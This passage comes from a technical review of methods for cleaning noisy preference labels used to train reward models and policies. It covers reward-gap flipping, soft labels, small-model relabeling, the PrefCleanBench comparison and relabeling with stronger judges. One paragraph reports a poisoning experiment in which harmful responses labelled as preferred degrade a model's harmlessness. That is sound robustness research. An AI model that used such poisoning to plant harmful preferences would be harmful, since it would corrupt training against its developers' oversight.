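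Wang and colleagues also sorted the training pairs by mean gap and trained a new reward model on each tenth. Models trained on either of the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on either of the next two were about 50% accurate. The remaining six tenths were useful for training, though the highest was not the best, apparently because the model overfitted to its easy pairs. When the team flipped the labels in the lowest two tenths, those pairs trained a model about as well as normal data did.

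Most of this result follows from the sorting, so it is weaker evidence of mislabeling than it looks. The lowest tenths contain the pairs whose labels contradict what the ten models learned, so a model trained on them learns the opposite preferences, and flipping the labels reverses this. The same would happen if the labels reflected a minority preference. GPT-4's labels are better evidence because they don't depend on the sorting.

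### Flipping, margins and soft labels

Wang and colleagues used the mean gap, $\hat\mu$, to retrain the reward model in several ways. The simplest was to flip the labels of the lowest 10% of pairs. A second method leaves the labels alone and adds a margin to the loss, where $\Delta$ is the new model's score gap:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - \hat\mu)$$

The new model has to score the two responses in a clear pair far apart before the loss becomes small, but suspect pairs have a negative margin, so their loss is small from the start. On the study-tips pair, the label's initial influence on the model falls from 0.5 to 0.003. That influence grows again if the model learns to score the rejected response much higher, so the margin only delays the harm from a wrong label.

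The third method replaces each label with a probability, $\hat p = \sigma(\hat\mu)$:

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\hat p\,\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-\hat p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

This loss is lowest when $\Delta = \hat\mu$, so the new model learns to reproduce the average gap of the ten earlier ones. The human label affects the new model only through those ten models. For the study-tips pair, $\hat p$ is 0.003, which effectively flips the label. The pair in which both responses only ask about the user's running plans has a mean gap of 0.0027 and becomes a tie.

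The team tested the retrained reward models on three versions of the validation set: one with the original labels, one with GPT-4's labels, and one with only the pairs where the two agree. On all three, the ordinary reward model's accuracy peaked at around 4,500 training steps and then declined significantly. The margin alone reduced the decline, while flipping and soft labels kept accuracy stable. The ordinary model had the highest peak on the original labels but not on the two sets that GPT-4 had cleaned, which suggests that it was matching errors common to the training and validation labels. Testing only on the original labels could therefore miss a real improvement.

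The differences were only a few points, about what the clean-equivalent formula predicts. If the noise rate is 25% and 84% of the flips in the lowest tenth are correct, flipping reduces the noise rate to about 18%. This is equivalent to having about 60% more pairs, which would add roughly one point of accuracy at the rate measured on TL;DR. Much of the benefit came from preventing the late decline, which a developer could also avoid by stopping the ordinary model's training at its peak.

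### Effects on the trained policies

Policies changed more than reward-model accuracy did. Wang and colleagues used each reward model to train a policy by reinforcement learning. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each policy's responses with those of a policy trained with the ordinary reward model. Each cell gives wins and losses on 100 prompts, and the rest are ties.

| Method | Harmful prompts | Helpfulness prompts | Summaries, familiar domain | Summaries, new domain |
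|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping | 66–10 | 20–20 | 53–42 | 53–35 |
| Margin | 22–6 | 21–21 | 65–25 | 49–36 |
| Flipping and margin | 59–6 | 28–16 | 67–25 | 52–34 |
| Soft labels | 69–7 | 24–16 | 64–28 | 61–34 |

On harmful prompts, the three methods that correct labels won by margins far too large to be due to chance, but on helpfulness prompts, none of the differences is clearly larger than sampling error. Wang and colleagues suggest that labels for harmful prompts may be especially noisy and that learning to be harmless may conflict with learning to be helpful. Another possible reason is that crowdworkers had to pick the more harmful response here, so anyone who absentmindedly picked the better one reversed the label.

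The pattern was the opposite for summaries. In the familiar domain, flipping labels alone won 53 to 42, which could be chance, while the margin won 65 to 25. OpenAI's labels are cleaner, so there is less to correct. The margin helps instead by teaching the model how much better one summary is than another.

The policies also did better on general benchmarks. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions that GPT-4 grades out of 10, flipping raised the score from 5.82 to 6.22 and soft labels raised it to 6.32. On the harder Arena-Hard, where the ordinary policy scores 50 by definition, flipping scored 55.2 and soft labels scored 55.3. But their responses were 8% and 14% longer, respectively, and LLM judges tend to score longer responses higher, so some of this gain may come from length rather than better content. The team tested only 7-billion-parameter models. Yeh and Li later included reward-gap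 cleaning among the thirteen methods in their benchmark.

### A small model that relabels the rest

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, avoid memorization by splitting the data. They train a small reward model on 30% of the human labels and use it to label the other 70%, ignoring the human labels for that portion. They measure the model's confidence by the size of the gap between its scores for the two responses. They then train a larger policy on the new labels with DPO.

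| Training labels | OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 65.7% | 60.4% |
| All of the small model's labels | 66.7% | 60.8% |
| Its most confident 50% | 67.8% | 64.0% |
| Its most confident 30% | 70.0% | 66.9% |

These figures are averages over Anthropic's harmlessness data, its helpfulness data and the two combined. The small models are OPT with 125 million parameters and Qwen with 500 million. Most of the gain came from keeping only the confident pairs, and replacing the human labels improved the result by at most one point.

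The small model's labels are as useful as the human ones, even though the two agree on only 63% to 69% of pairs. If 25% of the human labels are wrong and the small model errs independently, 64% agreement implies that the small model is wrong on about 22% of pairs. It can be slightly more accurate than the labels it was trained on because it learns their common pattern and avoids many of their random errors.

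Gold reward accuracy, the measure in the table, is the share of test prompts on which a gold reward model scores a policy's response higher after preference training than before. A policy that learned nothing from this training would score about 50%. The measure doesn't show how much better a response is, and any bias in the gold model affects it. The policies also had different starting points, because before DPO each learned to imitate the chosen responses, which the small model picked in one case and people picked in the other. If the small model's picks produced a weaker starting policy, a high score would be easier to reach in that case.

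The gain also depends on which human-label result is used as the baseline, because Afzali and colleagues report two for each model on the combined data. OPT trained on human labels scores 64.4% in one table and 71.5% in another, compared with 67.7% when trained on the confident 30%. Qwen scores 61.8% and 71.1% with human labels, compared with 71.3% with the confident 30%. Against the higher baselines, training on the confident 30% is 0.2 points better for Qwen and 3.8 points worse for OPT. Each result comes from a single training run.

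Their final method keeps all pairs and multiplies each one's loss by a weight:

$$C = 2\,\sigma(\text{score gap}) - 1$$

If the small model's probabilities are accurate, its label is wrong with probability $1-\sigma(\text{score gap})$, and $C$ equals one minus twice that error rate. $C$ is the best weight according to the clean-equivalent calculation, and it also beat keeping the top 30% or 40% on every dataset tested. GPT-4 preferred larger policies trained this way to their starting models on 56.3% of prompts for OPT and 83.1% for Qwen, compared with 53.1% and 77.8% for human labels. These gains of three to five points over human labels are probably a better guide to the method's value than the table above.

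Two further experiments show the limits of such self-cleaning. In the first, Afzali and colleagues added harmful responses falsely labeled as preferred to the small model's training data. As this share rose from 5% to 20%, the small model favored harmful responses more often, and the larger policy's gold reward accuracy on harmlessness prompts fell from 69.3% to 65.1%. In the second, the small model judged new responses that the policy wrote during training. Gold reward accuracy on HH-RLHF was 55.1%, compared with 85.3% when a dedicated reward model judged them. A small model that can clean the dataset it learned from may therefore still judge new responses poorly.

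### Selecting pairs by a policy's own probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every response, so it can help select pairs before any preference training. In *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025) take the log-probability of each response in UltraFeedback under the reference model and divide it by the response's length. They keep the pairs in which the two values differ by more than a threshold, regardless of which is higher. This method finds pairs whose responses differ clearly, and GPT-4's original ratings were further apart in the selected pairs. It does not use the labels, so it cannot find wrong ones.

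Training on 31% of the pairs raised Llama-3-8B's MT-Bench score from 7.40 to 7.80. Mistral 7B improved from 6.96 to 7.13 with 70% of the pairs but scored only 6.97 with 48%. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 7.74 to 7.88 with 57%. Diwan and colleagues compared several thresholds on the same benchmark used to report the gains, so the best scores somewhat overstate the improvement. They also did not compare against random subsets of equal size, so it is hard to tell whether the selection helped or the models benefited from less training. With a stronger penalty for diverging from the reference model, Llama-3-8B gained nothing or got slightly worse.

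Researchers disagree about which pairs are worth keeping. *Less is More* (2025) trains a small policy by DPO on 2,000 random pairs, then uses its score gaps to select pairs with a large margin. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) also uses a DPO-trained policy's gaps but keeps the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps, which look hardest. Each approach could suit different data. Wang and colleagues' reward models learned nothing from the HH-RLHF pairs with gaps near zero, but in a dataset with accurate labels, a small gap may indicate a difference the model has yet to learn.

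Other methods clean the data while the policy trains. According to *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026), ROPO alternates between training with a noise-tolerant loss and filtering out suspect pairs, while PerpCorrect corrects labels based on how predictable each response is to the model. Cho and colleagues' PLC-DPO begins with ordinary DPO because the policy and its reference copy start out identical, so their probabilities initially give no information about the labels. It then compares each pair's score gap with the running average and gives more weight to the reversed label when the gap is far below it. Some pairs always fall below average, even in a perfect dataset, so the method can partly reverse correct labels that already match the policy's ranking. Flipping a fixed 10% of the data carries the same risk.

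With no noise added to the datasets, PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. The next-best method averaged 55.5%. Results varied widely. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback won 66.9% on one benchmark and 42.5% on another, while a 7-billion-parameter model won at least 58% on all seven.

The size of the gain also depends on the judge. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejudged two of the comparisons for the 7-billion-parameter model, PLC-DPO's win rate fell from 61.4% to 56.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 76.9% to 61.3% on the small Vicuna benchmark. With the same judge, ROPO scored 56.5% and 55.0%, so reversing suspect labels (PLC-DPO) and filtering them out (ROPO) gave nearly the same result on AlpacaEval 2.

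## Thirteen cleaning methods compared under one protocol

Most of the gains described so far come from papers that tested their own method with their own choice of data, model and judge. PrefCleanBench, which Yeh and Li presented at NeurIPS 2025, compares thirteen cleaning methods under the same training and grading. It uses HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2, and tests both flipping and dropping flagged pairs with most of the detectors.

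### The methods and what they cost

In the simplest method, GPT-4o rates both responses from 1 to 10 and flags the pair if the rejected one scores higher. The reward-gap method follows Wang and colleagues, but with eight models instead of ten, and flags the pairs with the lowest average gap. The two voting methods use six public reward models with high RewardBench scores and 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. One flags a pair only if all six models score the rejected response higher, and the other flags it if at least four do.

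Two methods select data by prompt, without using the responses or labels. Both use a model called InsTagger to attach descriptive tags to each prompt. One keeps the 6,000 prompts with the most tags, and the other keeps 6,000 prompts that add new tags to the collection.

The last three methods use instruction-following difficulty (IFD), which compares how well Llama-3-8B predicts a response $y$ with and without the prompt $x$:

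$$\text{IFD}(x,y) = \frac{\text{ppl}(y \mid x)}{\text{ppl}(y)}$$

Here ppl is perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. A ratio above 1 means the prompt doesn't help the model predict the response. One version drops pairs whose chosen response has a ratio above 1, and a share of those with the lowest ratios. The other two subtract the rejected response's ratio from the chosen one's, then drop or flip the pairs with the smallest difference.

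Judging the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF with GPT-4o cost about $350. On four H200 GPUs, the votes took less than 6 hours and the reward-gap method took less than 16, mostly to train its eight models. Tagging took more than 24 hours, though faster software would shorten that considerably. Training a policy on the cleaned data takes at most three and a half hours on the same GPUs, so cleaning can take longer than training.

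### Training and results

Yeh and Li trained Llama-3-8B on each cleaned dataset in two stages, with one pass over the data in each. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, and the second was DPO on the preference pairs, with β set to 0.1. The baseline was a model trained in the same two stages on the original data.

A gold reward model, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, scored the models' responses to test prompts. GPT-4o also compared the model trained on cleaned data with the baseline on 200 prompts, with each pair of responses presented in both orders. Each cell below gives the average reward, followed by the win-tie rate in brackets. Rewards are comparable only within a column.

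| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, drop | 6.11 (49%) | 4.19 (67.5%) | 6.93 (73%) | 5.66 (47%) |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 (57%) | 3.99 (58.5%) | 5.75 (62.5%) | 5.30 (51.5%) |
| Reward gap, drop | 6.33 (68%) | 3.89 (68%) | 6.48 (66.5%) | 6.53 (63.5%) |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 (52%) | 4.11 (69%) | 6.13 (64.5%) | 5.21 (46.5%) |
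| Unanimous vote, drop | 6.28 (61.5%) | 4.05 (63%) | 3.27 (52.5%) | 5.21 (52%) |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.84 (62.5%) | 4.02 (63%) | 3.20 (55.5%) | 5.37 (42%) |
| Majority vote, drop | 7.29 (70.5%) | 4.25 (65%) | 8.48 (77%) | 6.83 (75%) |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 (69.5%) | 4.03 (63.5%) | 3.18 (55%) | 5.46 (49.5%) |
| Most tags | 6.72 (76%) | 4.00 (63.5%) | 7.03 (78%) | 6.52 (55%) |
| Most varied tags | 6.77 (69.5%) | 3.91 (63.5%) | 7.17 (71%) | 6.68 (62.5%) |
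| IFD, drop | 3.97 (38.5%) | 3.84 (58%) | 6.24 (67.5%) | 5.83 (53%) |
| IFD difference, drop | 5.82 (73%) | 3.99 (69%) | 7.11 (77%) | 6.75 (65%) |
| IFD difference, flip | 5.33 (56.5%) | 4.07 (65%) | 5.23 (66%) | 5.50 (47.5%) |

Dropping the pairs that a majority of the reward models contradict is the only method that raised the average reward on all four datasets, and it has the highest reward in every column. Five detectors were tested with both dropping and flipping, and dropping earned the higher reward in 16 of the 20 comparisons. Flipping improved on the original data in only three cases. Two were the voting methods on HH-RLHF, and the third was the reward gap on UltraFeedback, where the gain was a negligible 0.005. Flipping based on GPT-4o's verdict lowered the reward on every dataset.

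### Reading the win-tie rate

The win-tie rates look much better than the rewards. They are above 50% in 45 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset, while the average reward fell in 30 of the 52. The likely reason is that ties count as successes. If two equally good models tie on a share $t$ of the prompts, each wins half of the rest, so the win-tie rate is

$$\frac{1-t}{2} + t = \frac{1+t}{2}$$

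With 30% ties, a model that is no better than the baseline scores 65%. Ties are probably common when the judge gives whole-number scores out of 10, but Yeh and Li report no tie rates.

The UltraFeedback column gives a rough idea of the no-difference level. All thirteen methods score between 58% and 69% there, with a median of 63.5%, although ten of them lowered the reward. If most of these methods changed little, about 27% of the comparisons were ties, and the majority vote's 65% is no evidence of improvement. Each rate comes from only 200 prompts, so its standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, and the true figure could easily be 7 points higher or lower.

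The win-tie rate can be misleading. On UltraFeedback, dropping pairs by reward gap gave a win-tie rate of 68%, one of the highest in the column, yet average reward fell from 4.11 to 3.89. Two other reward models that Yeh and Li tried also scored the method below the baseline. Reporting wins and losses separately, as Wang and colleagues did, would have made such cases easier to interpret.

### Why dropping beat flipping

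Yeh and Li's explanation is that many flagged pairs have faults that flipping cannot fix, such as the poor prompts they found in HelpSteer2. Most of the 50 retained pairs they read for comparison had a clear instruction or a specific question. The explanation fits the HelpSteer2 results, where majority-vote dropping raised the reward and flipping lowered it by about one point.

The explanation holds only partly for HH-RLHF, because more of the flagged labels there are plain mistakes. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, an earlier study from the same group (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024), checked this dataset's labels against the votes of eight reward models. All eight disagreed with 7% of the labels, and five to seven disagreed with another 19%. Three people then reread a sample from each level of agreement. Among the labels that both these readers and all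 eight models rejected, the readers attributed 64% to mislabeling. In one mislabeled example, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the chosen response suggests letting the dog explain what it needs.

The benchmark results on HH-RLHF are consistent with that reading. Flipping did better than dropping for unanimous votes (6.84 versus 6.28) and slightly worse for majority votes (7.01 versus 7.29). This pattern is expected from the flip-versus-drop arithmetic if unanimous flags are right more often than majority flags.

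But the ranking of flipping and dropping by majority vote may be due to chance. In their 2024 experiments, graded with the same reward model, Yeh and colleagues got a reward of 7.40 from flipping and 7.14 from dropping. Flipping labels based on GPT-4o's judgment also raised the reward in those experiments but lowered it in the benchmark. They left the 2024 experiments out of later versions of the paper.

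The 2024 results also weaken the benchmark's conclusion that several judges work better than one. A single reward model reached 7.22, about as good as the committee. Yeh and Li base their case for the committee on a sample of HH-RLHF pairs on which GPT-4o and the majority vote disagreed. These pairs usually had two responses of similar quality, and some had two harmful ones. They argue that GPT-4o has to prefer one response, so it keeps about half of such pairs by chance, while the committee splits its votes and is more likely to drop them.

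Random choices would produce the opposite result. At least four of six models would contradict the label in 22 of 64 cases, or 34%, while a single judge would contradict it in 50%. The committee would drop more of these pairs than GPT-4o only if its members tended to choose against the label, or if GPT-4o often gave both responses the same score, which leaves the pair in the dataset.

The PKU-SafeRLHF results are harder to explain. Dropping the pairs that all six models contradict lowered the reward from 6.32 to 3.27, while dropping those that at least four contradict raised it to 8.48. Both steps removed the unanimously contradicted pairs, so the value of those pairs alone can't explain why the reward fell in one case and rose in the other.

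Both flipping runs ended at almost the same low level, 3.20 and 3.18. Results this similar look more like a shared fault in the runs than separate effects of cleaning. The other reward models also rated these policies far below the baseline, so the policies really were worse, whatever the cause. Yeh and Li don't report how many pairs each vote flagged, which would help identify the cause. Until someone repeats the experiment, the drop to 3.18 is poor evidence of how much harm flipping does.

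### Other algorithms and base models

Yeh and Li repeated the test with the two methods they considered best, majority-vote dropping and keeping the prompts with the most tags. They used seven other preference-training algorithms with Llama-3-8B, then four other base models with DPO. The table shows the number of settings in which cleaning raised the average reward.

| Method and setting | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
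|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, other algorithms | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Most tags, other algorithms | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Majority vote, other base models | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Most tags, other base models | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The majority vote also raised the reward on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF with the four other base models, which have between 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The increase was 0.7 to 1.4 on HH-RLHF and 1.4 to 2.7 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Its gains on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 were not repeated with these models. The largest increase was 0.11, and the reward fell in five of the eight cases.

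With the CPO algorithm, majority-vote dropping lowered the HelpSteer2 reward from 6.92 to 4.31, although the win-tie rate was 70.5%. With another algorithm, ORPO, it raised the UltraFeedback reward from 4.04 to 6.51, far above any other result on that dataset. Both results could be due to chance in a single run.

One of the seven algorithms is the robust DPO loss of Chowdhury and colleagues, which is meant to compensate for wrong labels without cleaning. On the original data, it scored below ordinary DPO on all four datasets. Majority-vote dropping improved it on all four, but it still scored below ordinary DPO trained on the original data. Either the label errors in these datasets evidently don't resemble the random flips the loss was designed for, or its settings didn't suit the datasets.

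### How much of the gain comes from better labels

The results of the two tag methods are the best reason to doubt that label repair explains the gains. These methods don't correct any wrong labels on the prompts they select. On HH-RLHF, their 6,000 prompts are less than 4% of the training set, yet they achieved 56% and 60% of the majority vote's gain in reward. On PKU-SafeRLHF, they achieved 33% and 40%. In 28 comparisons using the seven other algorithms, the majority vote earned a higher reward only 16 times than the method that keeps the most tags.

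Better prompts may explain this, but so may shorter training. On HH-RLHF, the tag methods train the model for about one twenty-seventh as many steps as the full dataset does. HH-RLHF's responses come from Anthropic's models of 2022 or earlier, so a newer model may benefit simply from imitating fewer of them.

The IFD results raise a similar doubt. If the difference between the two ratios is signed, the pairs with the smallest difference are those where the prompt makes the chosen response much easier to predict than the rejected one. Their labels should be better than average, yet dropping them still raised the reward on PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2.

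The vote does seem to help. Under DPO, it beat the most-tags method on both HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF with all five base models, usually by a wide margin. But the tag methods keep a fixed 6,000 prompts while the vote has no target size, so even this comparison can't separate the effect of which pairs are kept from the effect of how many.

Training on a random subset of the same size would separate the two, but the benchmark has no such control. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* includes one. It took a supervised fine-tuned model and trained it with DPO on either a full dataset or a random 10% of it. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' responses with those of a fixed reference model, with a correction for length.

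| Training data | Full dataset | Random 10% | 10% with the lowest reward gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| Skywork | 18.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% |
| RLHFlow | 18.7% | 18.6% | 19.9% |
| SHP | 17.8% | 16.6% | 17.9% |

The starting model won only 2.6% of comparisons, so a random tenth of the pairs provided nearly all of the benefit of DPO. On the Skywork dataset, training on that tenth worked better than training on the full dataset. Matching or slightly beating the full dataset with fewer pairs is therefore weak evidence that a method found wrong labels. Reward models depended more on the amount of data, and training them on a random tenth lowered their RewardBench accuracy by 1 to 6 points.

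The last column of the table shows results from keeping the pairs that reward-gap dropping discards first, those with the lowest gaps, including negative ones. The two studies computed their gaps with different models, so they did not rank the pairs identically. Still, their nearly opposite selections both produced policies that seemed at least as good as those trained on the full data on at least one measure.

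Another complication is that Yeh and Li also used the cleaned data for supervised fine-tuning. When they dropped a pair like the one about the dog, they removed both a bad preference label and a bad response that the model would have learned to imitate. When they flipped a pair with two harmful responses, the model imitated the other harmful response instead. Isolating the effect of the labels would require fine-tuning every model on the same responses and cleaning only the DPO data. ORPO skips the separate fine-tuning stage, but its loss also rewards imitating the chosen responses, so the ORPO results don't isolate the effect of the labels either.

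### Choosing the share to drop

The votes and GPT-4o have no setting for how many pairs to flag. For the reward-gap and IFD methods, Yeh and Li tried flagging 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of pairs and put the best result in the main table. They published all four results on each dataset for two of the dropping methods, reward gap and IFD difference. In seven of these eight cases, the main table shows the version with the highest win-tie rate. If four versions are equally good and differ only by sampling error, the best of them will look about 3.5 points better than it is. Picking the best version favored the tuned methods over the votes, so it cannot explain the majority vote's lead.

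Dropping between 20% and 30% of the pairs gave the highest reward in only three of the eight cases. The rewards therefore don't support Yeh and Li's conclusion that this range, which is close to the estimated noise rate of HH-RLHF, is best. On UltraFeedback, dropping pairs by reward gap gave a lower reward than the original data at every share tested, and the reward fell steadily as the share grew.

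These results also suggest how much the rewards vary by chance. As the share of data dropped by IFD difference on PKU-SafeRLHF rose from 10% to 40%, the reward went from 7.11 to 6.32, then to 6.93 and 6.72. Because the reward swung this much without a clear trend, the majority vote's gains of 0.14 on UltraFeedback and 0.33 on HelpSteer2 could easily be noise. Its gains of 1.29 on HH-RLHF and 2.16 on PKU-SafeRLHF are larger than any of these swings.

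Yeh and Li report only one result per setting, but a proper estimate of the variation between training runs would require repeated runs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of how to select pairs while a policy trains, reports means and variances over several random seeds for this reason. In response to the NeurIPS checklist question about statistical significance, Yeh and Li pointed to their scores from additional reward models. Those scores test the grader, but they don't show how much the results would differ in a second training run.

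### Related models as cleaners and graders

The gold reward model that graded the policies is closely related to a member of the voting committee, though it is not a member itself. According to *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024), its developers built it by further training an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model on HelpSteer2. Skywork had trained that model on the same 80,000 pairs as its 27-billion-parameter model (*AdaJudge*, 2026), and the committee includes a later version of the larger model.

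The majority vote tends to keep pairs whose labels match what Skywork's models learned. A policy trained on those pairs may therefore score well with a related grader even if people would see no improvement. The grader's training data also included HelpSteer2, one of the datasets tested.

Yeh and Li addressed this concern by rescoring every policy with two other reward models, QRM and OffsetBias. Under both, majority-vote dropping improved on the original data for HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. For UltraFeedback, it showed a small gain under OffsetBias, but the original data scored higher than all thirteen cleaned versions under QRM. QRM is not fully independent either, because the committee includes a larger model from the same series.

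GPT-4o, which took no part in the vote, also rated majority-vote dropping favorably on the three datasets where both extra graders found a gain, with win-tie rates between 70.5% and 77%. Using the same judge for cleaning and grading did not guarantee a good result. On HH-RLHF, the model trained on data GPT-4o had cleaned by dropping pairs scored only 49% when GPT-4o compared it with the baseline.

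Yeh and Li used human annotators to check only one of these comparisons, between the baseline and the model trained after majority-vote dropping. The annotators and GPT-4o judged the same 50 pairs of HH-RLHF responses, with one response from each model. Yeh and Li describe the agreement between the annotators and GPT-4o as high, but they don't report how often the annotators preferred the model trained on cleaned data.

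## Relabeling with stronger models

A stronger model trained elsewhere can catch some of the consistent errors that self-cleaning misses, and it costs far less than a team of people. But its labels also reflect its own preferences, and a stronger model doesn't always produce better labels. GPT-4o, for example, was one of the weaker cleaners in Yeh and Li's benchmark.

### How a model relabels a pair

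The judge can score each response separately or compare the two directly. Separate scores make it easy to set a quality threshold or to rank more than two responses, but whole-number scores often tie. A direct comparison usually yields a winner, though the winner can depend on which response appears first.

This position bias matters because published datasets list the chosen response in a fixed place. A judge that favors the first response would confirm most labels if it always saw the chosen one first. Shuffling the order turns the bias into random error. Judging every pair in both orders and accepting only verdicts that stay the same exposes the bias but requires twice as many judgments. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models compare responses on individual qualities, using both orders. They left two models out of part of the analysis because of severe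 position bias.

A judge's answers may also vary from one run to the next. Averaging several runs reduces this variation but does not remove a bias that appears in every run.

If the judge prefers the response that was originally rejected, researchers can flip the label or drop the pair. They usually drop ties. When a dataset has more than two responses per prompt, they can also build a new pair from the best and worst responses. The new pair may contain different responses, so a later gain in training may not come from the label alone.

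### Argilla's early repairs

Intel's orca_dpo_pairs contains 12,859 pairs. The chosen response always came from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo, on the assumption that the stronger model always writes the better answer. *Clean an existing preference dataset*, a tutorial from Argilla, which makes annotation software, tests that assumption. Argilla shuffled the two responses in each pair, recorded their order, and had GPT-4 Turbo score both and explain the scores. Argilla then marked equal scores as ties and swapped the labels when the rejected response scored higher.

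GPT-4 Turbo reversed about 2,000 labels and declared about 4,000 ties, so it confirmed the original label in only slightly more than half of the pairs. Excluding ties, it reversed more than a fifth of the labels. GPT-4 Turbo belongs to the same family as the models that wrote the chosen responses, so if it favors that family's style, it probably missed some errors.

For training, Argilla dropped ties, pairs whose chosen response scored below 8, and pairs whose prompts closely matched training questions in GSM8K, a set of school math problems. This left 5,922 pairs. Argilla reports that a model tuned on them did better than the same model tuned on all the original data, but the tutorial gives no scores. The last two filters removed about 3,000 pairs, more than the number of flipped labels, so it is unclear how much the flips helped.

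Argilla's earlier repair of UltraFeedback dealt with a simpler fault. Some of the dataset's overall scores were wrong, so pairs built from them could have a poor response marked as chosen. One can rebuild the pairs without new judgments by using GPT-4's ratings of the four separate aspects, but the rebuilt pairs can still include ties. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) note in *When Data Is the Algorithm* that GPT-4 often gave both responses in a pair the same score, which makes the choice between them arbitrary.

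### A change of labeler in SimPO

A direct test of relabeling would keep the prompts, responses and training method fixed and change only the judge. *SimPO* (2024), which introduced a variant of DPO, comes close. For each UltraFeedback prompt in its training data, a reward model picked the best of several responses as chosen and the worst as rejected. The first version of this data used PairRM, a small model that compares responses two at a time, and a later version used the stronger ArmoRM.

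With the new labels, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 40.5% to 47.5%, and its length-corrected win rate rose from 44.7% to 53.7%. The responses became about 3% shorter, so length doesn't explain the gain. On Arena-Hard, the win rate rose from 33.8% to 36.5%. That increase could be due to chance, since the 95% intervals reported for similar models extend about two points either way.

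The labeler was not the only thing that changed. SimPO's loss compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the response's length in tokens, and $\gamma$ is a margin by which the chosen response should win. The first version used β = 2.5 and γ = 1.4, and the second used β = 10 and γ = 3. The required gap in average log-probability, γ/β, therefore fell from 0.56 to 0.30, while the larger β made the loss more sensitive to differences in that average. *SimPO* describes careful tuning of such settings as crucial. It is also unclear whether both versions used the same responses. The nine-point gain therefore combines the effects of better labels and new settings, in unknown proportions.

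### What 75% agreement implies

Djuhera and colleagues checked five common DPO datasets: UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2, a code dataset, and two mixtures, TuluDPO and ORPO. TuluDPO is by far the largest, with 272,898 pairs, and includes much of UltraFeedback. They scored both responses in every pair with FsfairX, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Its scores matched only 70% to 80% of the labels in four of the five datasets. Agreement was higher on the code dataset, whose makers had inserted bugs into the rejected programs.

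Djuhera and colleagues call this reward model independent, but its training data came from UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and another public dataset, so the check on UltraFeedback is partly self-cleaning. They also ran a second reward model, from Skywork, on TuluDPO and ORPO and found a broadly similar spread of score gaps, with more strongly negative ones.

Some of the quarter of labels that the judge contradicts may be correct, because the judge also makes mistakes. If the judge is wrong on a share $a$ of pairs, the labels are wrong on a share ε, and their errors are independent, the judge and the labels agree with probability $(1-a)(1-\varepsilon) + a\varepsilon$. The table shows what 75% agreement would then imply for 100,000 pairs. The last three columns use the clean-equivalent formula.

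| Judge's error rate | Wrong labels | Flags that are right | Untouched | Flip all flags | Drop all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22% | 84% | 31,000 | 81,000 | 71,000 |
| 10% | 19% | 68% | 39,000 | 64,000 | 68,000 |
| 15% | 14% | 49% | 51,000 | 49,000 | 67,000 |
| 20% | 8% | 27% | 69,000 | 36,000 | 68,000 |

Flipping every flagged label means adopting the judge's labels, including the wrong ones. It beats dropping only if the judge is wrong on less than about a tenth of the pairs. Dropping helps about as much in every row of the table, because a pair keeps a wrong label only when the judge and the annotator make the same mistake. In practice, both tend to err on close pairs, so more wrong labels survive than the table suggests. The table still helps explain why flipping labels based on GPT-4o's verdicts did badly in Yeh and Li's benchmark, and why dropping is the safer default when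 the judge's accuracy is unknown.

### UltraMix

Djuhera and colleagues dropped pairs when the reward model disagreed with the label, then built a new dataset, UltraMix, from the remaining pairs in the five datasets. Llama-3.3-70B rated each prompt's quality and difficulty and assigned it to a task category. For the first version of UltraMix, they kept pairs whose prompt was rated "good" or "excellent" and harder than "very easy". From these, they kept only pairs whose chosen response scored above the lowest quarter for its dataset, or in the top fifth for the code dataset. Removing duplicate prompts left 170,000 pairs.

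This version did poorly on code and on following precise instructions, so the team brought back 17,000 pairs, mainly math and code. They then added back 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs whose prompts were only average. The final UltraMix has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, and 81% of them come from TuluDPO.

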